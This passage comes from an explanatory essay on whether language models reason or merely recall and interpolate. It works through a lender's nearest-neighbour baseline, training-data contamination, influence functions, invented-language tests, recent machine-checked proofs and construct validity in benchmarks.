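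A simple program that ignored the link and read the list directly could answer four of the seven families of questions designed to prevent shortcuts. In many cases the description contained only one suitable list, so the program didn't need to follow the link. Similarly, a lender looking for the repayment record of an applicant's guarantor doesn't need to know who the guarantor is if the file contains only one repayment record.

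They rebuilt these questions with four lists that gave four different answers, so that only the link identified the right one. On the rebuilt questions, the best of 11 shortcut programs scored 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows the language model's results before and after further training on such questions.

| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
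| Four lists, with the link | 32.3% | 99.8% |
| Four lists, link deleted | 26.8% | 23.4% |
| One list | 60.2% | 99.8% |
| Same answer when only the link moves | 95.6% | 0.11% |

Before training, the model could quote the link correctly, but changing the link to point to a different list left its answer the same in 95.6% of cases. Someone who saw the correct quotation in its output might have assumed that the model used the link. After training, its answer nearly always changed with the link, and deleting the link reduced its accuracy to chance. No program that ignores the link could produce that pattern. However, the evidence covers only one construction and one training run, and following a link to a list is a very simple form of reasoning.

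Wu and colleagues also narrowed their main claim. Their new format for describing crystals improved accuracy by 19.3 points over a plainer one, but by only 1.96 points on questions where both formats contained the necessary information. Where the plainer format left that information out, the improvement was 46.7 points. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from information missing from the baseline, the same problem that makes an unmatched comparison with kNN misleading.

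### What each manipulation isolates

| Manipulation | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swap labels on fixed examples | Whether the labels influence the answer | Whether the model votes, fits a trend or infers a rule |
| Move definitions to other labels | Whether the model follows the written rule when it conflicts with familiar names | Whether it applies the rule when nothing conflicts |
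| Replace names with neutral ones | How much the answer depends on knowledge linked to the names | Whether the model recognises the data anyway |
| Randomise the outcomes in the examples | Whether the model uses the pairing of features and outcomes | How it combines those pairs |
| Use only near or only distant examples | How much accuracy depends on closeness | Whether the model averages near cases or adjusts them by a local rule |
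| Ask for the rule as well as the prediction | Whether the model can state a rule that fits its answers | Whether it uses a rule it cannot state, or states one it does not use |
| Shuffle explanations between cases | Whether the final prediction depends on the explanation | Whether the explanation derives the answer or only hints at it |
| Move a link that determines the answer | Whether the model uses that step | Whether the ability extends to other kinds of problem |

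## What the model already knows from its training data

When a matched comparison supplies eight past borrowers, kNN can use only those eight. The language model can also use whatever it retained from its training text, which for some versions of Meta's Llama 4 ran to 30 trillion tokens. A critic can therefore accept that the model did more than average the retrieved examples and still deny that it reasoned, because it may have recalled the answer or averaged over similar cases from its training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) mentions the view that language models perform "approximate retrieval" by combining nearby training documents. If this view is right, the comparison is between two nearest-neighbour predictors, and the language model wins because it has more examples to draw on.

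This objection fits some of Zhao and colleagues' training-run forecasts better than others. For runs that trained an existing model further, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill score of 0.69 with three related runs in its prompt, while the method that transferred the shape of those runs scored 0.30. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.68 without the related runs, so almost all of its lead came from prior knowledge or from a better reading of the first 20% of the run. For runs that trained a model from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67 without the related runs, below the transfer method's 0.72, and 0.85 with them, so prior knowledge alone can't explain its lead there.

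### Test questions in other words

Contamination means that the model's training data included the test questions or their answers. AI companies usually look for it by searching the training text for passages that share long strings of characters with the test. This misses what Spiesberger and colleagues call semantic duplicates, which are passages that state the same problem in different words, or a more general problem that the same method solves.

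They looked for such duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. They embedded a 1% sample of the main training text and all of the data from later training stages, found the items closest to each test question, and had another language model judge whether each item was the same problem as the question. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

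Training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, raised its accuracy on the other half from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on exact copies of the first half raised it about as much. The model had not seen the second half in any form, so it must have learned something about the type of problem. Its score on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, although that score was close to chance.

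In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed in four reworded duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real data. Three models trained this way were 10 to 11 points more accurate on unseen MuSR problems than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of this gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse late in training.

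The effect also varied between benchmarks. Training on reworded puzzles from the logic benchmark ZebraLogic barely helped. Training on texts that were merely close to the test questions in embedding space did not help on any of the three benchmarks, so training on related text apparently does not have the same effect as training on the problem itself.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

A lender could test the model only on loans whose outcomes became known after the model's training cutoff. This rules out recall of those outcomes, provided that the developer states the cutoff accurately and later training stages add no newer data. But most new loans resemble old ones, and a test question written in 2026 can have the same meaning as one from 2015, so the model may still apply a familiar pattern to a new case.

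Another option is to rename the people, companies or columns in the test. This makes it harder for the model to recognise a particular record, but the MuSR result suggests that practice on one version of a problem can carry over to another with different details. Renaming columns also removes information that a careful reasoner would use, such as which number is the applicant's income.

Invented tasks give the best protection against memorised answers, because no training document contains the answers. But researchers have to build these tasks from familiar parts, such as arithmetic or grammar, so a model can still reuse procedures from its training. The tasks may also differ so much from loan decisions or drug interactions that success on them is weak evidence of how well the model would handle either.

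### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also try to find out which training documents an answer depends on. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the change from a single trained model. The influence of document z on an answer q is roughly

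I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on a text changes with small changes in each weight, and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. The score is high when training on the document changes the weights in a way that also makes the answer more probable.

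In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. Among the 500 most influential documents, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero.

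The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often explained a method. For the slope questions, text or code that calculates a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever the numbers, whereas each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedures from many documents rather than look up answers.

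They had to work with a random sample of documents, and they acknowledge that the opposite conclusion is still possible. If the models relied on a few rare documents containing the answers, the sample could easily have missed them. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents were not among the most influential.

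That argument depends on whether the influence scores find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence* (November 2026) by training small models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that only the model with those sentences learned, an average of 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts, while 66% mentioned just one. Even when a model has learned a fact from particular sentences, most of the top-ranked sentences may not state it.

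The absence of an answer from the top 500 documents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The contrast between factual and mathematical questions is harder to dismiss, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. But the method may detect a distinctive name such as Mount Everest more easily than a common number such as 21, which could explain some of the contrast.

A cruder approach compares word sequences. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a measure called distributional memorisation, which is the rank correlation between a language model's token probabilities and those calculated by counting how often each token followed the same words in the training text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found no significant memorisation in this sense for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics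 problems. Larger models also wrote more word combinations that never occur in the training data. These results count against copying, but a model could reword a memorised solution without affecting the measure.

The newest work avoids some of these problems by controlling what the model learns. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests tracing methods on fictitious facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) separates worked examples, which train a model to combine several facts, from single facts, which cover material that the worked examples leave out. This design can test whether a model can link facts that it has never seen linked, which tracing cannot establish for a commercial model with unknown training data.

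### A vote over the whole training corpus

The language model may beat kNN only because it has a larger store of examples. A fairer comparison would give kNN the same store, letting it search the model's entire training text for the cases most like the query and vote over them. If the model still won by a wide margin, it would have to be doing more than this kind of search can do.

Outsiders can't run this test on the leading companies' models, because the companies don't publish their training data. Even with open data, the search takes a lot of computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calls comparing every training document directly with every test question intractable, and trains a classifier to estimate the results instead. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips to embed their 260 GB of text. At that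 pace, the full Olmo 3 training text would take up to 200 days on the same chips. A large company could do this, and smaller searches have already been run. *Reproducibility Report* (2025) re-examines a system that retrieves neighbours from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and briefly trains the model on them before each prediction.

Finding the right neighbours is also hard. The closest training text was a semantic duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, while 76% had a duplicate among the closest 100. A 1-NN predictor would miss most of the useful documents, and a vote over more neighbours would include many useless ones. Most documents also have no label to vote with. A web page about a failed business may contain evidence relevant to a loan applicant, but someone would have to convert it into "repaid" or "defaulted", and using a language model to do this would add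 the model's own knowledge to the baseline.

### Language models with a nearest-neighbour store

One kind of system avoids the problem of missing labels by predicting the next word, which the text already supplies. Xu and colleagues analysed one such system, which combines a vote among similar passages with a language model's prediction. The store of passages grows quickly because it needs a vector for every token. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the store takes nearly 500 GB for Wikitext-103, a collection of about 100 million words, even with the smallest GPT-2 model. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens would need well over 100,000 terabytes.

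In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) tested whether such a store improves more than next-word prediction. They added two stores, one at a time, to three models with seven or eight billion weights. The general store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store improved next-word prediction on its own kind of text. Each also brought small gains on most datasets for tasks that mostly require recognising familiar patterns, such as classifying sentiment or topic. With the general store, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on customer reviews rose from 74.6% to 77.0%.

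On most multi-step tasks, the store either had no effect on scores or lowered them. Llama-2-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general store and to 13.5% with the textbooks. Geng and colleagues then tested the best case for the vote, in which the right answer was always among the neighbours. The table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B in percent.

| Task | No store | General store | Right answer among the neighbours |
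|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, school science | 55.8 | 53.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions, questions typed into a search engine | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine two facts | 25.1 | 24.5 | 49.9 |

Even with perfect retrieval, the system missed half of the HotpotQA questions. One question was which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an earl of Northumbria, went to live. Answering it requires combining a passage that says the town was York with another that says York lies on the Ouse and the Foss. The search found the passage about York, but it also found one about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, which "was founded" in Reading. The vote raised the probability of "Ouse" from 0.02 to 0.03 and of "founded" from 0.01 to 0.08. Geng and colleagues found that in a counting question about violins, trombones, a flute and trumpets, the neighbours supplied numbers from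 unrelated problems, and the system answered 10 where the model alone had correctly answered 11.

These results count against the simplest form of the objection. If a larger store and a search for similar passages were enough to solve multi-step problems, adding them should have helped. But the stores were tiny compared with a modern training corpus, and the way the system mixes the two predictions could itself block a correct answer. At the highest weight tested for the neighbours' vote, 0.3, a correct word that gets every neighbour's vote but no support from the model has a probability of 0.30. A wrong word that the model gives a probability of 0.5 would still beat it, with 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

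Two papers from 2026 found that the contents of the store also matter in systems that put retrieved text in the prompt. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, ordinary mathematical web pages often lowered scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, whereas excerpts from other models' written reasoning raised GPT-5's score in one test from 86.7% to 91.7%. Retrieving the same models' final outputs helped less, so the benefit came from the steps rather than only from seeing related problems. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* reports similar gains from stored procedures in mathematics, science and programming. Recall can therefore contribute to multi-step problems by supplying a method for the model to apply.

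### Languages that do not exist

If no stored answer exists and the prompt contains no examples, success cannot come from recalling the answer or from a vote among examples. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues created these conditions with invented languages. They described each language's rules to GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, which they tested with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each. They also searched eight large training corpora for 19 characteristic strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

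One task was to write a story in a language made of letter pairs that are rare in English. These pairs made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output. When the prompt listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up 0.2%, so GPT-4o was following the instruction and not just repeating letters from the prompt.

A harder task required translation between two invented languages. In the first, the ending -qw marks the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so copying an ending changes the tense. All the models' answers were closer to the right translation than random strings were. In another version, the answer had to consist of digits and punctuation marks that did not appear in the prompt. Qwen with written reasoning reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer,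 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes matched it exactly. No other model scored above GPT-4o's 0.06, and neither did Qwen without written reasoning.

That difference within one model is better evidence for reasoning than most gaps between a model and kNN, because the written steps let the model succeed on a task with nothing to look up. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that models can follow abstract rules, and explicitly don't present this as evidence of "reasoning". The sharp drop in performance when digits replaced letters also suggests that the models depend heavily on familiar forms. And the prompt stated the rules, whereas a model given eight past borrowers has to find any rule itself.

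### Proofs of problems that were open

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest cases in which a model had no known answer to recall. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are far less focused than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved this local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension, and a day later OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, identifies a newly constructed differential equation as the key to the proof.

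OpenAI also announced a computer-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any program can solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true. A model that repeated the prevailing view in its training data would have got this wrong.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, OpenAI released a broad range of results on open problems from an internal model, many with Lean proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems with results out of about 4,000 that the model attempted.

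Someone still has to check that a problem was really open. In late 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to AIChief, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 was new. The company says that a general-purpose model produced it and that outside mathematicians checked it.

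A new proof can still combine known methods. One mathematician told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026), that ideas very similar to those in the unit-distance proof were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them. The proof's novelty therefore rules out recall of the answer but not recall of the methods. This doesn't make the proof less of an achievement, since human mathematicians also build on earlier methods. A Lean check doesn't help to show whether the model recalled the methods, because it establishes that a proof is correct, not how the model found it. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that one of OpenAI's proofs introduces its crucial step without explanation and that the Lean version adds no understanding.

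The proofs refute the general claim that language models can only look up answers or average over known cases. They don't show what causes the gap in a particular kNN comparison, partly because the systems and conditions are different. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The small models that Wang and colleagues tested on tables had to answer with a single token. A proof-writing system can also check its attempts and discard the failures, but nobody can check a loan forecast until the borrower repays or defaults.

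Using the same system for both tasks wouldn't answer the question either, because a model that can reason may not do so every time. A lender who used the model that proved the local smoothing conjecture would still have to find out whether it reasoned from the eight past loans or recalled what usually happens to similar borrowers.

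## From a benchmark score to a claim about reasoning

Anyone who concludes that a language model reasons because it outscores a nearest-neighbour baseline is using a difference in scores to infer an ability that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists face the same problem when they use a questionnaire to measure intelligence or depression. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

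### Four checks on the gap

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) explain the main checks for construct validity using the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from 1961. A test has content validity if its items cover everything it is meant to measure. The Beck questionnaire fully covers six of the nine official criteria for depression, partly covers two and omits agitation. A language model's gain over a nearest-neighbour baseline covers much less of reasoning. At best it tests inference from a few labelled cases, not proof or planning. Many queries don't even need an inference, because all the neighbours have the same label.

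Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. If the gap between a model and the nearest-neighbour baseline measures reasoning, models with a large gap should also be good at working out invented rules. Discriminant validity means that the test agrees less with tests of other abilities, so the gap should be less closely related to factual recall than to success with invented rules.

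A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. Alaa and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's score on medical exam questions predicts its accuracy on real patients' records. The lender could check whether the models with the largest gaps on last year's loans also do best on a new type of loan with few precedents.

The problem for these checks is that the gap gives the same information as plain accuracy when comparing models on one dataset. Every model that receives the same examples has the same kNN baseline. If kNN scores 70% and two models score 80% and 84%, their gaps are 10 and 14 points. Subtracting 70 changes neither the ranking of the models nor any correlation with another test.

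Across datasets, the subtraction does matter, but it can mislead. GPT-4o-mini's gap was one point on AG News and 20 on SST-2. Its own score was only three points higher on SST-2, while kNN's was 16 points lower, so the gap grew mainly because the embeddings grouped sentiment badly. If model scores M and kNN scores K were unrelated across datasets and varied equally, the correlation between the gap and the kNN score would be

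corr(M − K, K) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

A large gap would then usually mean a weak baseline.

### What existing benchmarks measure

For *Measuring what Matters* (November 2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, 18.5% of which were about reasoning. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so the percentages that depend on judgement are approximate.

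The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

- Define the ability.
- Measure only that ability, with separate baselines for any other skills the task requires.
- Choose representative items.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Check for contamination.
- Use statistical methods to compare models.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the claim to validity.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument before anyone treats a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

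*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched those on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched each other. The paper also compared two statistical models for pairs of benchmarks, one that gave each language model a single ability and one that gave it two. The second ability improved predictions of individual answers by 0.016 AUROC for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from each other at least as much as they differ from knowledge benchmarks.

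A shared score format predicted similar rankings between benchmarks better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. A correlation between the gap and a reasoning benchmark could therefore arise because both are measured using short answers with exact marking.

Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities that improve together as companies build better models, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a latent-variable model, which treats each score as the result of a few unobserved abilities plus error. Fitting an ordinary model of this kind to the scores of thousands of language models on a set of difficult tasks produced one dominant factor. This factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks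 shared, and it largely tracked the number of weights in each model.

Kearns then added model size, measured by the number of weights, to the analysis as an influence on the abilities. Three main factors replaced the dominant one, including one for tasks that require keeping track of several steps. All three still correlated with size. On tasks left out of the fitting, the new method's average squared error was about a fifth lower than a rival method's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns does not claim that the factors cause the scores. The kNN gap is best compared between models of similar size, because a larger model will tend to have a larger gap, better recall and better reasoning scores.

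### A network of predictions

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should write down how reasoning relates to other abilities before they build a test for it. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a set of such predicted relations. In a leading theory of human abilities, for instance, reasoning includes continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and people who reason well tend to have good working memory. Freiesleben gives emotional intelligence as an example of an ability that should be unrelated to reasoning.

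Kearns doubts that researchers can apply a human theory to language models without distorting it, because people have no equivalent of model size. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need revision but would still start from it, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense.

A short network for the kNN gap could look like this.

| What the lender measures | Prediction if the gap reflects reasoning | Result that would count against it |
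|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on invented rules, among models of similar size | Rises with the gap | No relation to the gap |
| Factual recall, among models of similar size | Related to the gap less closely than invented rules are | Related to the gap as closely or more closely |
| Accuracy on distant queries where the same rule holds | The model stays accurate while kNN gets worse | The model gets worse along with kNN |
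| Benefit of written reasoning | Larger when the answer takes more steps | Equally large for one-step answers |
| Answer format and order of examples | Little effect on the gap | A large effect on the gap |
| Lead over the combined baseline | Clearly above zero | Zero or negative |

The last row matters most. If the model does no better than a fitted mixture of the nearest-neighbour vote and its own answer without retrieved examples, the gap is no evidence that it reasoned about those examples. If recall also predicts the gap as well as invented rules do, the lender should drop the reasoning interpretation for that dataset.

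Other mismatches are harder to interpret. On Wang and colleagues' tables, the models no longer beat the neighbours' vote when a query was far from its neighbours and those neighbours disagreed, but nobody knows whether any simple rule still held for such queries. Freiesleben points out that a failed prediction can mean a bad test, a wrong theory or both, and would usually suspect the test first. Suspecting the test could become an excuse for ignoring every failure, so the lender should decide beforehand which results would count as a refutation.

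### What rejecting the vote establishes

The null hypothesis in a matched comparison is that, on queries of this kind and with these examples, the model is no more accurate than this particular nearest-neighbour vote. A significant gap in the model's favour rejects that hypothesis but doesn't show why the model did better. The model may have used a better measure of similarity, fitted a trend, recalled something, combined two answers, reasoned, or done something nobody has thought of.

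A hypothetical example shows how little this can support any one alternative. Suppose the lender considers four explanations, exactly one of which is true, and a large gap is equally likely under the last three.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of a large gap if true | Probability after a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Recall | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| Local regression | 20% | 80% | 38% |
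| Reasoning | 10% | 80% | 19% |

The vote is now a very unlikely explanation, and the probability of reasoning has nearly doubled. But recall is twice as likely as reasoning, as it was before the test. A larger sample would rule out the vote with more certainty, but it would not change that ratio.

A test result can change the probability that the model is reasoning only if the competing explanations predict different results. Suppose the model passes a test that it would pass 80% of the time if it were reasoning, but 10% of the time under each of the other three explanations. The probability that it is reasoning then rises from 19% to 65%. This is why success on a task with an invented rule that takes several steps can be better evidence of reasoning than a much larger gain over the nearest-neighbour baseline on film reviews.

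### When a failed test misleads

A small gain over the baseline does not prove that a model cannot reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusing. Similarly, a language model may fail to answer in the required format even though it assigns the right answer a high probability.

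Many language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes this to models receiving text as tokens instead of single letters. The error is therefore weak evidence about whether they can count.

Format can also change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier study that included worked examples in its prompts. On four benchmarks that required free-form answers to match a label exactly, the two studies' rankings had a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. Desai and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to formatting, although only three models appeared in both studies.

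Appeals to hidden competence also need a limit, because otherwise no failure could count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* requires a better explanation of the failure than that the model lacks the ability. The lender can test such an explanation. For example, if a model fails because it has to answer in a single token, its score should rise when it can write out its steps.

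### Success that breaks under small changes

Researchers disagree about how much any set of test scores could show. Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that high scores mostly reflect overfitting to benchmarks and superficial patterns. GPT-4 answered 65% of one benchmark's public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor also warns that a task that requires insight from people may not require it from a machine; chess programs, for example, play superbly without any general ability to think.

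Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes a similar case in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. One example is a word problem about someone who picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, of which five are smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever their size, but irrelevant details like this one made several models much less accurate. Similarly, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models judging whether one sentence follows from another do well on test sets that resemble their training data but quickly get worse on others.

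Critics reply that this kind of scepticism can become impossible to refute. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests that models that outperform people may have learned patterns from many examples, an explanation that could fit almost any success. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, therefore challenges sceptics to name in advance a test that would change their minds, and to hold people to the same standard. People might sometimes fail such a test, since *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that those who can correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistake a number like 798 for odd.

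Fodor and Mitchell's testable standard is that performance should hold up when a problem changes but its right answer doesn't. Much of their evidence comes from models that are now old. Fodor also objected that a benchmark of research-level mathematics graded only final numerical answers, but this objection doesn't apply to the computer-checked proofs of 2026. Those proofs still don't show that a gap between a language model and a nearest-neighbour baseline on loan data would remain if irrelevant details were added or the records were reworded. Testing that would require rerunning the comparison with those changes.

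### Behaviour as the standard

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current models have general intelligence, and their method applies equally to reasoning. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their point that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their evidence as increasingly demanding levels, from ordinary conversation to olympiad medals and then revolutionary discoveries.

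On a stronger version of this view, "reasoning" can mean nothing more than reliable success across varied tests. Gilestro comes close to this, arguing that "real understanding" belongs in a theory only if it makes a difference that people could detect or that helps explain something. The lender's model would then be reasoning if it kept its lead with renamed columns, new loan types and distant applicants, and there would be no further fact to discover about whether it reasons.

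In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Even if each borrower had only four features with ten possible values each, the lender's prompt of eight labelled borrowers and one applicant could take more than 10³⁸ forms. Maudlin answers that the table's size is irrelevant, because the example shows that correct behaviour and intelligence are different things.

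For real systems, size rules out a lookup table but little else. A nearest-neighbour vote can also answer all 10³⁸ prompts, using a program a few lines long. Behavioural evidence of reasoning therefore has to come from tests that short procedures like this one fail.

### Evidence from inside the model

Maudlin thinks behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we know they have brains like ours. For machines, we would need to know how they produce their answers. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) replied to Chen and colleagues that the known mechanism of language models already explains their behaviour without appeal to understanding. On this view, a claim of general intelligence would need evidence of behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain.

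Requiring a language model to do something that does not follow from its mechanism is too strong a test of reasoning. Everything a program does follows from its mechanism, so no program could pass, however well it reasoned. "Predicting the next token" also does not specify how the network makes the prediction, and transformers can implement both a nearest-neighbour rule and a regression.

It is more reasonable to ask for evidence about which procedure the network uses. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some internal activations from one run into the other and see how the output changes. If a model compares an applicant's instalment with their spare income, copying in the activations that represent a larger instalment should make it more likely to predict default, even though the neighbours'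 labels haven't changed.

Current findings are more general than that. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that different reasoning operations form separate clusters in a model's activations, but GPT-5 identified the operations and people checked only 84 passages. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) found that internal representations keep changing while a model works on reasoning tasks but stay fairly stable on other tasks. On over 60% of tasks, the answers researchers read from the activations before the model wrote anything were more accurate than the answers it then wrote. However, reading an answer from the activations doesn't show how the network reached it.

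Freiesleben objects that this research has mostly explained narrow behaviour, such as addition, and has not yet connected internal structures to something as broad as reasoning. Outsiders also can't inspect many leading models. Nwadike and colleagues therefore prefer to test the steps a model writes out. They would check that each step is valid, then change one that should matter and see whether the answer changes accordingly. They accept that written steps can misrepresent what the model did, and want researchers to measure how often this happens. Even a complete map of the network wouldn't by itself settle whether the model reasons, because someone would still have to decide which procedures count as reasoning.

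### Whether interpolation excludes reasoning

That decision depends partly on how interpolation is defined. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two definitions that are broader than averaging retrieved labels. Balestriero and colleagues call a prediction interpolation if the new case lies inside the convex hull of the training cases, meaning that some weighted average of those cases, with no negative weights, reproduces it.

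With many features, few new cases fall inside the convex hull of the stored records. Given 1,000 records and 1,000 independent features, a new case has an 86% chance of being higher or lower than every record on at least one feature, which puts it outside the hull. A kNN vote on that case would count as extrapolation, although it only repeats labels from those records.

François Chollet's definition concerns the features a network has learned. A network may transform its inputs so that cases far apart in the raw data become close together, and then interpolate between them. Suppose one past borrower had 500 a month to spare, owed an instalment of 300 and repaid. Another had 400 to spare, owed 600 and defaulted. A new applicant has 5,000 to spare and would owe 4,850. On the raw figures, the applicant is slightly closer to the borrower who defaulted, so 1-NN predicts "defaulted". But if the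 program first subtracts the instalment from the spare income, the borrowers' margins are 200 and −200, and the applicant's is 150. The applicant is now much closer to the borrower who repaid, so 1-NN predicts "repaid".

The second prediction is interpolation, because 150 lies between −200 and 200. It also matches the loan officer's calculation, which the working definition counts as reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which one subtraction is not reasoning because the program doesn't choose its steps or decide when to stop. So people who agreed on every detail of this program could still disagree about whether it reasons.

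Other disagreements don't depend on what "reasoning" means. Patching or carefully chosen applicants could show whether a model calculates the margin. Experiments could also show whether it inferred the rule from the eight borrowers or had already learned it in training, and whether it could add a step that none of the examples included, such as accounting for a guarantor's income.

A model may reason on some queries and interpolate on others. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that, depending on their training data, models can follow precise steps on well-structured tasks and fall back on pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous. The same model might then calculate the margin for an applicant with clear records but rely on resemblance to the examples for one with incomplete records. A single gap between the model's score and the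 baseline's would average over both kinds of case.
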